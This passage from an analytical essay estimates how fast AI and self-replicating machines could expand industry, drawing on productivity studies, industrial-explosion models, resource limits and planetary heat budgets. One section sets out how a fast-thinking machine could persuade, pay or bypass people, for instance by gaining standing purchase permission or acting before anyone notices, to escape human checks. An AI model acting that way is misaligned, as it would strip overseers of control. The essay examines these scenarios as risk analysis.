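To get these estimates, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They avoided developers from the same year because many who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The matched groups followed similar trends before adoption. But the developers chose when to adopt, and some may have adopted just as they took on more work.

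Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, combine and publish what the tools write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and anything well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only to keep the numbers simple, the output Y of a single stage is

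Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-generated work coming in and H is the human effort. With both at 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent, and making X infinite raises it by only 26 per cent. At a stage like this, a machine that writes code a million times faster barely beats one that writes it twice as fast. The formula stops applying if the machine can take over the human effort as well.

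The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications across four large online marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in the three months after release had not risen in any of them. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it counts releases without measuring how much each one contains, so 30 per cent understates the gain if developers now put more into each release.

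*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2.

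That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is 1.46 times. Two other methods put the average gain from adoption at 14 and 18 per cent. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limit on spending on the tools and had a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

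The extra code then needed review. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled this mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

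### Persuading, paying or bypassing people

The software company kept up by removing people from part of the process, and it did so without a machine tricking it. Other companies have the same incentive, because a firm that waits for human review may lose business to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky would add that a capable machine could avoid delays by persuading people, paying them or bypassing them.

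Fast thinking would probably help most with persuasion. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have more than five and a half hours to choose its next sentence during a two-second pause in a telephone call. Copies of it could talk to many thousands of people at once. The listeners would still think at their usual speed, and a board that meets monthly might not decide anything until its next meeting. But one decision can remove many later delays. For example, if a manager lets the system buy equipment without asking, later purchases no longer have to wait for approval.

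Money can shorten delays caused by a shortage of workers or a low place in a queue, but it can't speed up every physical process. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, which is more than 750 subjective years for the machine. The machine would also have to obtain the money, and large purchases might attract attention.

A system can bypass people most easily when every remaining step of its plan runs on computers. Plans that involve physical work are harder to complete without people. For people not to slow such a plan down, the system would need control of equipment that could do the whole job, including its own repairs and deliveries, and either standing permission to use that equipment or a way to take it. Anyone who wanted to stop the work would also have to notice it too late or lack the means to stop it.

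A plan could also include many human steps and still go quickly if few of them had to wait for one another. Fifty week-long approvals take nearly a year in sequence, but only a week if fifty offices work at the same time. Working in parallel helps much less with physical labour, because the machine can copy itself in a moment but can't make more electricians. Until there are enough robots to replace them, the number of electricians limits how many buildings it can wire.

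## How fast machines could build more machines

A machine that needs more robots can set the ones it has to building them. If the new robots and their factories can do the same, the stock grows by a constant proportion, and its pace depends on the doubling time, the time in which it becomes twice as large. A stock of N₀ robots that doubles every T years grows in t years to

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply the stock by 1,024. They take ten years if T is one year, and 20 weeks if T is two weeks.

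The speed ratio does not appear in this formula. If a group of factories needs a year to produce a second group like itself, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human waits 10,000 subjective years for each doubling. Thought helps only by shortening the doubling time T, for example through lighter designs or better scheduling. No amount of thought can eliminate T entirely, because concrete needs time to harden and turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy.

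The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would by itself raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Growth with the methods of 2017

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series by Damon Binder, estimates how long a whole economy would take to double in size. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in the United States in 2017.

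*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes its data mainly from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, includes the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

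Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder can use all this data to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum.

With a single industry the calculation takes one line. Let a be the share of output that goes on materials, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b the value of the equipment behind each dollar of yearly output. The growth rate is then

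g = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

Suppose that producing $100 of output a year takes $60 of equipment, and that $50 of that output goes on materials and $10 on replacing equipment. The remaining $40 a year buys new equipment worth two-thirds of the existing stock. If that money is reinvested continuously, the stock doubles in about a year (0.693 ÷ 0.667).

These figures are only illustrative, but they are close to Binder's result for 398 industries. With many industries, the calculation also involves finding the mix of products that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be nobody to staff additional factories.

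The table gives the doubling time in years as Binder adds complications one by one. The middle column allows for maintenance and other stoppages, and the last column assumes every plant runs every hour of the week.

| Assumption added | Round the clock, with stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and everything is reinvested | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.88 | 0.55 |
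| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Equipment takes a month to arrive, buildings six | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robot costs matter little here because robots pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. In Binder's detailed tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years, which doesn't quite support his claim that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

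Fuel is a larger problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. At the costs Binder projects for 2030, running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. At present costs, he puts it closer to two years than one. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

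These figures all apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no country has. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the United States would need to reach that mix. Even with full reinvestment, energy production would take about four years to double after complete automation, and about two more to double again.

### Better methods and longer waits

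Faster thinking could first help by making better use of methods that engineers already know. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers removing the offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments that a workforce of machines would not need, bringing average plants closer to the best ones, and replacing durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would contribute very little relative to the size of the economy for nearly all of its working life.

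The maximum growth rate Binder calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with expensive equipment. If robots make labour cheap again, some of the old methods become the better choice. With all these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Waiting becomes more important as growth speeds up. Suppose each unit of equipment produces a units of new equipment per year, and everything it produces takes L years to come into use. The growth rate then satisfies

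g = a × e^(−gL)

With a delay of six months, the formula gives these doubling times:

| Yearly output per unit of equipment | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

Making the equipment a hundred times more productive speeds up growth only about eight times if the six-month delay stays the same. To get the full benefit, a designer would also have to cut that delay to less than two days. Binder's calculation excludes regulatory delays and assumes that robot crews match the fastest demonstrated construction times. It still includes the time needed for concrete to set, furnace linings to cure and new chip factories to reach a good yield.

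### A power system that repays its energy in ten days

In an electrified version of the 2017 economy, power generation grows most slowly. The electricity industry would need about 1.6 years to generate the power used, directly or indirectly, to build a duplicate of itself. By the same measure, the steel industry would need 19 days and the machine tool industry 29. Binder therefore asks how fast an energy system could grow if engineers designed it purely to reproduce.

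He starts with the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers ten megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. The stock of such panels can then grow by at most a tenth per day, so it takes at least about seven days to double. Doubling takes less time than payback because new panels start contributing energy before the old ones have produced as much as they took to make.

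Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel only has to last one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a family of crystals, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of the film weighs about 100 grams.

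At a sunny site, a square metre receives about 200 watts averaged over day and night. The film would convert a quarter of that to electricity and lose a fifth of the result to dust, heat and resistance, leaving 40 watts. Making it takes 4.08 million joules, so the payback time of the film alone is

4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

A usable system also needs cables, converters and something to supply power at night. Binder's design stores energy in batteries that turn iron ore into iron and the iron back into rust. He calculates that a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. The equipment that converts and carries the electricity accounts for about two-thirds of that time. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for making each material, and if every process reached it,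 the same design would take 3.4 days. A cleverer engineer could shorten that only by using less material or different materials.

If panels took 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make them, and nothing else took time, the system could double every 7.2 days. But making a panel uses energy before the panel produces any, and that delay slows growth. Aluminium spends about a day in the smelter, and a field of panels that robots finish at sunset generates nothing until morning. The average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days. With that delay and a equal to 1 ÷ 10.4 per day, the formula for delays gives a doubling time of 8.7 days.

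Building the factories also takes energy. A smelting cell that lasts one year takes 2.6 trillion joules to build, and the aluminium it produces in that year takes about 62 trillion joules to make. Making 16 days' worth of aluminium therefore takes as much energy as building the cell. In a slow-growing economy, the construction energy is spread over so much aluminium that it adds little to the total. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, it is a much larger share, because the average cell is less than three weeks old and has produced very little.

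To include this cost, Binder adds a term that grows with the growth rate itself:

effective payback time = P + gC

The payback time without factories, P, is 10.4 days. C, which combines the energy requirements of all the factories, is 154 days squared. The growth rate is at most one divided by the effective payback time, or 0.054 per day, so the doubling time is at least 13 days. Adding the delays in supplying materials and building the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's and no delays, the estimate is 32 days.

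The design rests on several assumptions:

- Robot labour is cheap and plentiful, both in the factories and in the fields.
- Panels, batteries and factories need to last only a year.
- Double-layered perovskite cells work outdoors for that year. The best have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody yet makes them on a large scale.
- A catalyst in the batteries, which researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, also survives the year.
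- Factories stand close together and receive materials just when they need them.

Binder finds that even if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport and waiting, the doubling time would still be no more than about a month. At about 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power use, the system's perovskite would require more iodine than all known reserves hold, though seawater contains plenty.

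Nobody has built any of this, and Binder advises against taking the precise figures too seriously. He designed the system with help from Claude, which also estimated the size and construction time of each type of factory. Still, the energy required is spread over so many components that one bad estimate would probably not raise the result from ten days to a hundred.

If the rest of the economy could keep up with this power system, the doubling time would fall 27-fold, from about 1.2 years to 16 days. Thought could produce this gain, since it depends on better designs for machines and supply chains. But a machine that thinks a million times faster than humans would have the same 16-day doubling time as one that thinks a thousand times faster, unless it found a better design.

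### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how runaway growth in physical production might begin once machines build the machines that do the work. They call this growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might carry a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to machines might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three gains gives a factor of 12, which they round to ten. Their forum summary, also called *The Industrial Explosion*, suggests that this could happen within a few years.

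That looks optimistic, because the estimates come from differences between today's workers and firms, and some of those differences reflect things that advice can't supply, such as a good location. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares average plants with the best ones and treats only about a third of the gap as something AI could close. Ten times the output would also need far more materials and power, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years just to double.

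In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and the factories become fully autonomous. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the initial doubling time would be about a year. Their first method starts from the roughly two years that American manufacturing takes to produce goods equal in value to its own equipment, which better management by AI might cut by half or more. Another method starts from their calculation that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to a year or two because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI labour would be cheaper. Their agreement with Binder is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent, since they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

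They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubled every year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and the doubling time would have fallen to six or seven weeks.

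The same pattern would produce infinitely many robots after six years, so it has to fail at some point. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate it to the number of robots that sunlight could power. Their middle estimate for the doubling time at that point is a few hours, and their most aggressive one is less than a second. No factory could copy itself in a second, and they don't claim that one could. They also warn that one type of equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

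The third stage is nanotechnology. Extremely small machines can copy themselves faster because they have less to build and more surface, relative to their size, through which to take in materials, though they also face physical limits. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of about a week.

Machines could gain from this without being microscopic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a cruder calculation in which most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller. Ovens and electric motors don't scale this way, so he settled on machines a fifth of normal size and got a doubling time of about five weeks. An economy of these small machines would later have to build a full-sized one.

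### Flies, rats and algae

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate how fast machines could eventually multiply by looking at how fast organisms do. Bacteria can double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build up to complex machinery. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

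Comparing mach 

ines to fruit flies leaves out most of the supply chain. Fruit flies eat sugar that a plant has already made using sunlight. A fly in an orchard is like a robot factory that receives free electricity, refined metal and finished chips. If the fruit supply had to grow as fast as the fly population, the two together could grow no faster than the trees. The same is true of rats and grain.

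Algae are a fairer comparison because they start from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours, so physics permits a solar-powered system to copy itself far faster than Binder's. But algae produce only more algae and, as Binder points out, can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. A system that did these things would need more material and time.

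### Starting from today's factories

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from existing factories and suppliers. They estimate for Epoch AI that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that yearly output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a much older business, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

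They then look at earlier surges in demand to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In the Second World War, yearly growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but still took four years to become a large industry. Judging by the most comparable cases, a surge could shorten the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months.

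A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. A Western firm could instead convert a car plant in six to ten months. Most parts are plentiful. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about three million thigh reducers a year. At six per robot, that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any.

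If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Making a billion robots would take a century at 10 million a year, but less than seven years if production kept doubling every year from that level.

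These estimates are for an expansion run by ordinary engineers and managers, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. So they don't contradict Binder, who expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation. They are still useful for checking forecasts of the early years, when there are too few robots for self-replication to help much.

### Supply chains

The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that robots would have to mine and transport the materials for these factories, but those robots would have to come from the factories. She argues that nobody can produce much more of one advanced product without producing more of everything that goes into it, which means changing the whole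 world economy. She expects the robot revolution to take "decades at best".

The circular dependency she describes does not prevent growth. Steel mills already contain steel, and machine tools already make machine tools. An input-output table includes these dependencies, so Binder's doubling time of about a year already accounts for them. Her point about changing the whole economy is stronger, and his work partly supports it. He agrees that production would have to shift heavily towards machinery and metals, and that energy output could not double within two years.

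They also count from different starting points. Hossenfelder expects AI to outsmart people before long, but she was judging a prediction about the next few years, including the time needed to invent capable robots. Binder starts when AI and robots can already do every job. His four years could follow a decade or more of development, which would bring the total close to hers.

Binder is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains than panels and cables. He finds it hard to work out from physics how fast their production could grow. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck, since making more of them means expanding a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replies that chips are only a small share of the equipment, so the economy could compensate by making the chip industry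 larger, but he adds that he hasn't investigated the question in detail.

His reply works better for slow growth than for fast growth. Suppose a chip takes 90 days to make. If the economy doubles once a year, it grows by 19 per cent in that time, so chipmakers need a slightly larger share of its resources. If the economy doubles every 16 days, it grows almost fiftyfold in that time, so work on the chips for today's robots would have had to start in an economy a fiftieth of the size. An industry that would use 1 per cent of resources if production were instantaneous would then need about half of them. Growth would have to slow unless someone found a much faster way to make chips, or robots that needed far fewer of them.

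### Starting stock, permission and unfinished tasks

The amount of machinery an autonomous industry starts with matters less than it first seems, because the industry soon outgrows it. In a simplified model, Binder supposes that investors divert 13 per cent of national output into building such an industry. Total output then doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. A 130-fold cut in investment therefore delays the doubling by about seven years, which makes little difference to whether the change happens this century but matters a lot to anyone who predicts it within two years of the machine's arrival.

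The time needed to get permission is harder to calculate. Hossenfelder counts slow approvals as part of the process, whereas Binder's faster estimates leave them out. Binder expects competition to overcome these delays, because if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring one, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that didn't. This is a good reason to think a worldwide ban would be difficult, but a weaker reason to expect growth at the maximum rate, because a permissive country might still depend on a cautious one for chips or ore.

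The owners would also have to keep reinvesting. One reader of the series asked who would buy so many products, and another answered that rival states in an arms race could absorb any amount. That is possible, but it depends on what people or machines want, which can't be determined from an input-output table. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, and his calculations don't justify the word "will" in the title of his summary.

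The last difference concerns tasks that machines can't yet do. The economists Jones and Tonetti treat the tasks in an economy as complements, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, hold back total output. When they stop further automation in their model, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

Binder argues that the economy could still grow a lot if a few tasks required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had worked on the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers. He expects that by then machines could probably do the remaining tasks too.

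This assumes that the displaced workers can do the work that remains. Most of them could probably do cleaning, but very few could adjust the machines that print advanced chips, and training the rest might take years. The time available to automate the remaining tasks depends on the pace of growth. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take more than four years if the economy doubled every year, but only about ten weeks if it doubled every 16 days.

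## What changing the planet would take

The number of doublings needed to reshape the planet depends on what counts as reshaping it. The most useful measures are probably the land an industry covers, the power it uses and the heat it releases, because the amount of land is fixed and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, put the sunlight the Earth absorbs at about 239 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and over the whole surface. The surface has an area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is

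239 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.22 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 122,000 TW

This is about 6,100 times as much as people use.

Nearly all of the 20 TW people use ends up as heat, but spread over the whole Earth it comes to only 0.04 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide people have added to the air traps roughly 50 times as much. A machine could therefore change the climate with quite a small industry, by altering the air or the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects. The forecasts discussed here mostly involve industries so large that they would change the climate as a side effect.

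### Covering the land

Binder's solar film, the design behind the 16-day doubling time, would deliver about 40 watts per square metre. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and covering all of it would yield

40 × 1.49 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 6,000 TW

Binder gives the same total. It is too generous, because it treats Scotland and Antarctica as if they were as sunny as a good desert site. He puts present power use at 18 TW, so reaching 6,000 TW takes

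log₂(6,000 ÷ 18) ≈ 8.4 doublings

If each doubling takes two years, roughly what Binder expects for an automated economy running on solar power at present costs, panels cover all the land in about 17 years. If each takes 16 days, they cover it in about 134 days. Human power use has grown much more slowly. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated it at 12 TW in 1998 (*Nanomedicine, Volume I*, 1999), and it reached 20 TW by 2022, which implies a doubling time of about 33 years. At that pace, the 8.4 doublings needed to cover the land would take some 270 years.

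The 17-year and 134-day figures both assume that robots do all the work and that their owners keep reinvesting. They differ mainly in the equipment. The 17-year figure assumes panels like today's, while the 134-day figure assumes Binder's untried one-year film and short-lived factories. The 134-day figure also covers only the power system, so robots and chips would have to multiply just as quickly.

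The 134-day estimate is for growth from 18 TW of the new system, none of which exists yet. Reaching the same size from one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would take 22.5 doublings, or about a year. In the last 16 days of that year, robots would have to lay film over half the world's land, and the film alone would weigh about 7.5 billion tonnes.

The raw materials might run out first. Binder compares the amount of each element his system needs with known reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably extract today. The last column here follows from his figures:

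| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for all land (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

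Caesium and iodine would run short before the second doubling is complete, about a month into the faster expansion. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium. Copper may be more of a problem than he allows. By his own table, the system would exhaust known copper reserves when it covered less than a fifth of the land, though he writes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of it. Even with deposits that are not yet worth mining, copper would last only to about 1,700 TW.

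None of these is a hard limit. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses, and reserves grow when miners look for more. But an industry that doubled every 16 days would have to keep changing its designs and testing each new one. The film also wears out after a year, so robots would have to recover its elements or mine more.

The effect on people would depend on which land the panels covered first. Cropland covers about a tenth of all land, enough for panels producing about 600 TW. An industry that started there could cover all of it in about five doublings, which would take ten years at the slower pace and 81 days at the faster one. The Sahara, at about nine million square kilometres, has room for the first four doublings, so power production could grow sixteenfold without taking much farmland.

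### Heat from sunlight and heat from fusion

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that the Sun already supplies, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power release new heat. For solar power this is nearly right. A panel turns some of the sunlight it absorbs into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it, so the total heat equals the sunlight absorbed. Panels add heat only by making the surface darker, so that it absorbs some sunlight the ground would have reflected back towards space.

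Suppose a square metre of desert receives 200 watts of sunlight. Sand that reflects 35 per cent of it would absorb 130 watts, and a solar panel that reflects 10 per cent would absorb 180. The panel would therefore add 50 watts of heat, more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. A panel that replaced dark forest, which reflects 15 per cent, would add only 10 watts. If panels on all the land lowered its reflectivity by an average of ten percentage points, the Earth would absorb about 6 watts per square metre more and warm by a little under 2 °C. These reflectivities are only illustrative, but they suggest that covering the land with panels would do far more damage by displacing what is there than by heating the planet.

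A panel on the ground can't absorb more sunlight than reaches it. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, has no such ceiling, and neither does solar power that satellites collect in orbit and beam down. To estimate the warming, assume that the atmosphere stays as it is and that the heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature. If machines add q watts per square metre, the average temperature rises from 289 kelvin (16 °C) to

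T = 289 × ((239 + q) ÷ 239)^(1/4)

| Heat released | Times present power use | Watts per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 TW | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 °C |
| 2,000 TW | 100 | 3.9 | 1.2 °C |
| 6,000 TW | 300 | 12 | 3.5 °C |
| 20,000 TW | 1,000 | 39 | 11 °C |

The last column leaves out the further warming that warming causes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, so the real warming would probably be larger. At 20,000 TW, warming the whole ocean by 11 °C would take about a century, although the surface would warm much sooner.

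Scientists worried about waste heat long before anyone proposed self-building factories. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko's warning that, at the rate energy use was then growing, heat from human activity would rival the Sun's in less than 200 years. Growth has since slowed, but the paper calculates that even 1 per cent a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At that rate, power use takes nearly 700 years to grow a thousandfold. The same growth would take 20 years if power use doubled every two years, and about 160 days if it doubled every 16 days.

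### The runaway greenhouse

A thousandfold increase might make the warming unstoppable. Normally a warmer surface radiates more heat, which brings the planet back into balance. But as the oceans warm, water vapour fills the air until hardly any heat from the surface can pass straight through. Then only the upper atmosphere can radiate to space, and its temperature barely depends on how hot the surface gets. If the planet takes in more heat than this layer can radiate, the surface keeps warming. Goldblatt and Watson explain that this process, called the runaway greenhouse, ends only when the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvin and glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

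Calculations put the runaway greenhouse limit at 290 and 310 watts per square metre. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, use 295 in a study of planets heated from within by tides. They add this internal heat to the starlight a planet absorbs and compare the sum with the limit, and the same method works for heat from machines. The Earth absorbs 239 watts per square metre, which leaves a margin of 56, or about 28,600 TW, 1,400 times present power use. Kane and Miles also note that a perfectly black Earth would absorb 340 watts per square metre and exceed the limit without any extra heat. Panels on the ground could not make the Earth that dark, because clouds above them account for much of the reflection.

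The true margin may be smaller. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) simulated the atmosphere in three dimensions and found that dry air over the subtropics lets out more heat than simpler models allow, which makes the climate more stable. Even so, the runaway began when average sunlight reaching the Earth rose from 341 to 375 watts per square metre. At the Earth's present reflectivity, that means absorbing only about 24 watts more per square metre. The climate amplified this warming as ice melted and clouds formed higher up, where they trapped more heat. When the researchers stopped the clouds and ice from responding, the runaway did not begin until sunlight exceeded about 400 watts per square metre.

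If heat from machines acts like extra sunlight, 24 watts per square metre corresponds to about 12,000 TW, or 600 times present power use. A thousandfold increase lies between this estimate and the earlier one, so it might or might not start a runaway. Either way, it would seriously endanger land animals and plants, because some land surfaces in the simulation reached around 100 °C while the climate was still stable.

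### Boiling the oceans

Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends with a far larger release of heat. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, tiny fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour, solar cells darken the sky, crops fail, and the oceans boil as the planet reaches temperatures only machines can stand. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible. They describe the boiling as a by-product of using the oceans as coolant, and refer readers to a later paper by Freitas.

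That paper, Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, supplies the figures for a check. The oceans have a mass of 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms, each kilogram takes 4,200 joules to warm by one degree, and most of the water is at about 4 °C. Heating it all to 100 °C therefore takes

1.36 × 10²¹ × 4,200 × 96 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules

One possible benchmark is the power needed to hold the Earth's surface at 100 °C under the present atmosphere. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth would radiate about 2.8 times as much as it does now. Machines would have to supply the difference, about 220,000 TW, which is 11,000 times present power use. If all of this heat went into the water, the oceans would reach 100 °C in about 80 years. Allowing for the extra heat that a steamy atmosphere could still radiate raises the time to about 90 years. With the same allowance,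 heating the oceans at 50,000 TW would take about 800 years.

The oceans would not boil away even at 100 °C, although the heat would already have killed the fish. Goldblatt and Watson point out that water evaporating from a hot ocean adds weight to the atmosphere. By the time the water reached 100 °C, the air pressure would have doubled, raising the boiling point. Some liquid would remain until 374 °C. Turning the whole ocean into steam would take about 3 × 10²⁷ joules, or roughly 440 more years at 220,000 TW.

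Eighty years seems slow for machines that copy themselves every hour, and they could grow faster. If a one-kilowatt generator doubled every hour, total output would pass 220,000 TW in two days. About six hours later, it would reach 17 million TW, enough to heat the oceans to 100 °C in a year. Seawater could supply the fuel. About one in 6,400 of its hydrogen atoms is deuterium, and fusing all of it would release tens of thousands of times the energy needed for that heating.

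So the scenario depends almost entirely on the generators. Nobody has built a fusion plant that supplies a city with electricity, let alone one that can build another in an hour. Binder leaves fusion out of his estimates because it is still speculative and would probably need large plants that take a long time to build. Using the ocean as coolant makes physical sense, since cold water can absorb heat much faster than the Earth can radiate it. But the ocean can absorb only a limited amount, and after that the machines' heat output would again be limited by how fast the planet can radiate it.

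Freitas's paper supports less of this scenario than the reference to it suggests. His machines get their energy from living things, and he calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. That would warm the oceans by about a hundredth of a degree. Heating them to 100 °C would take more than 5,000 times as much energy.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

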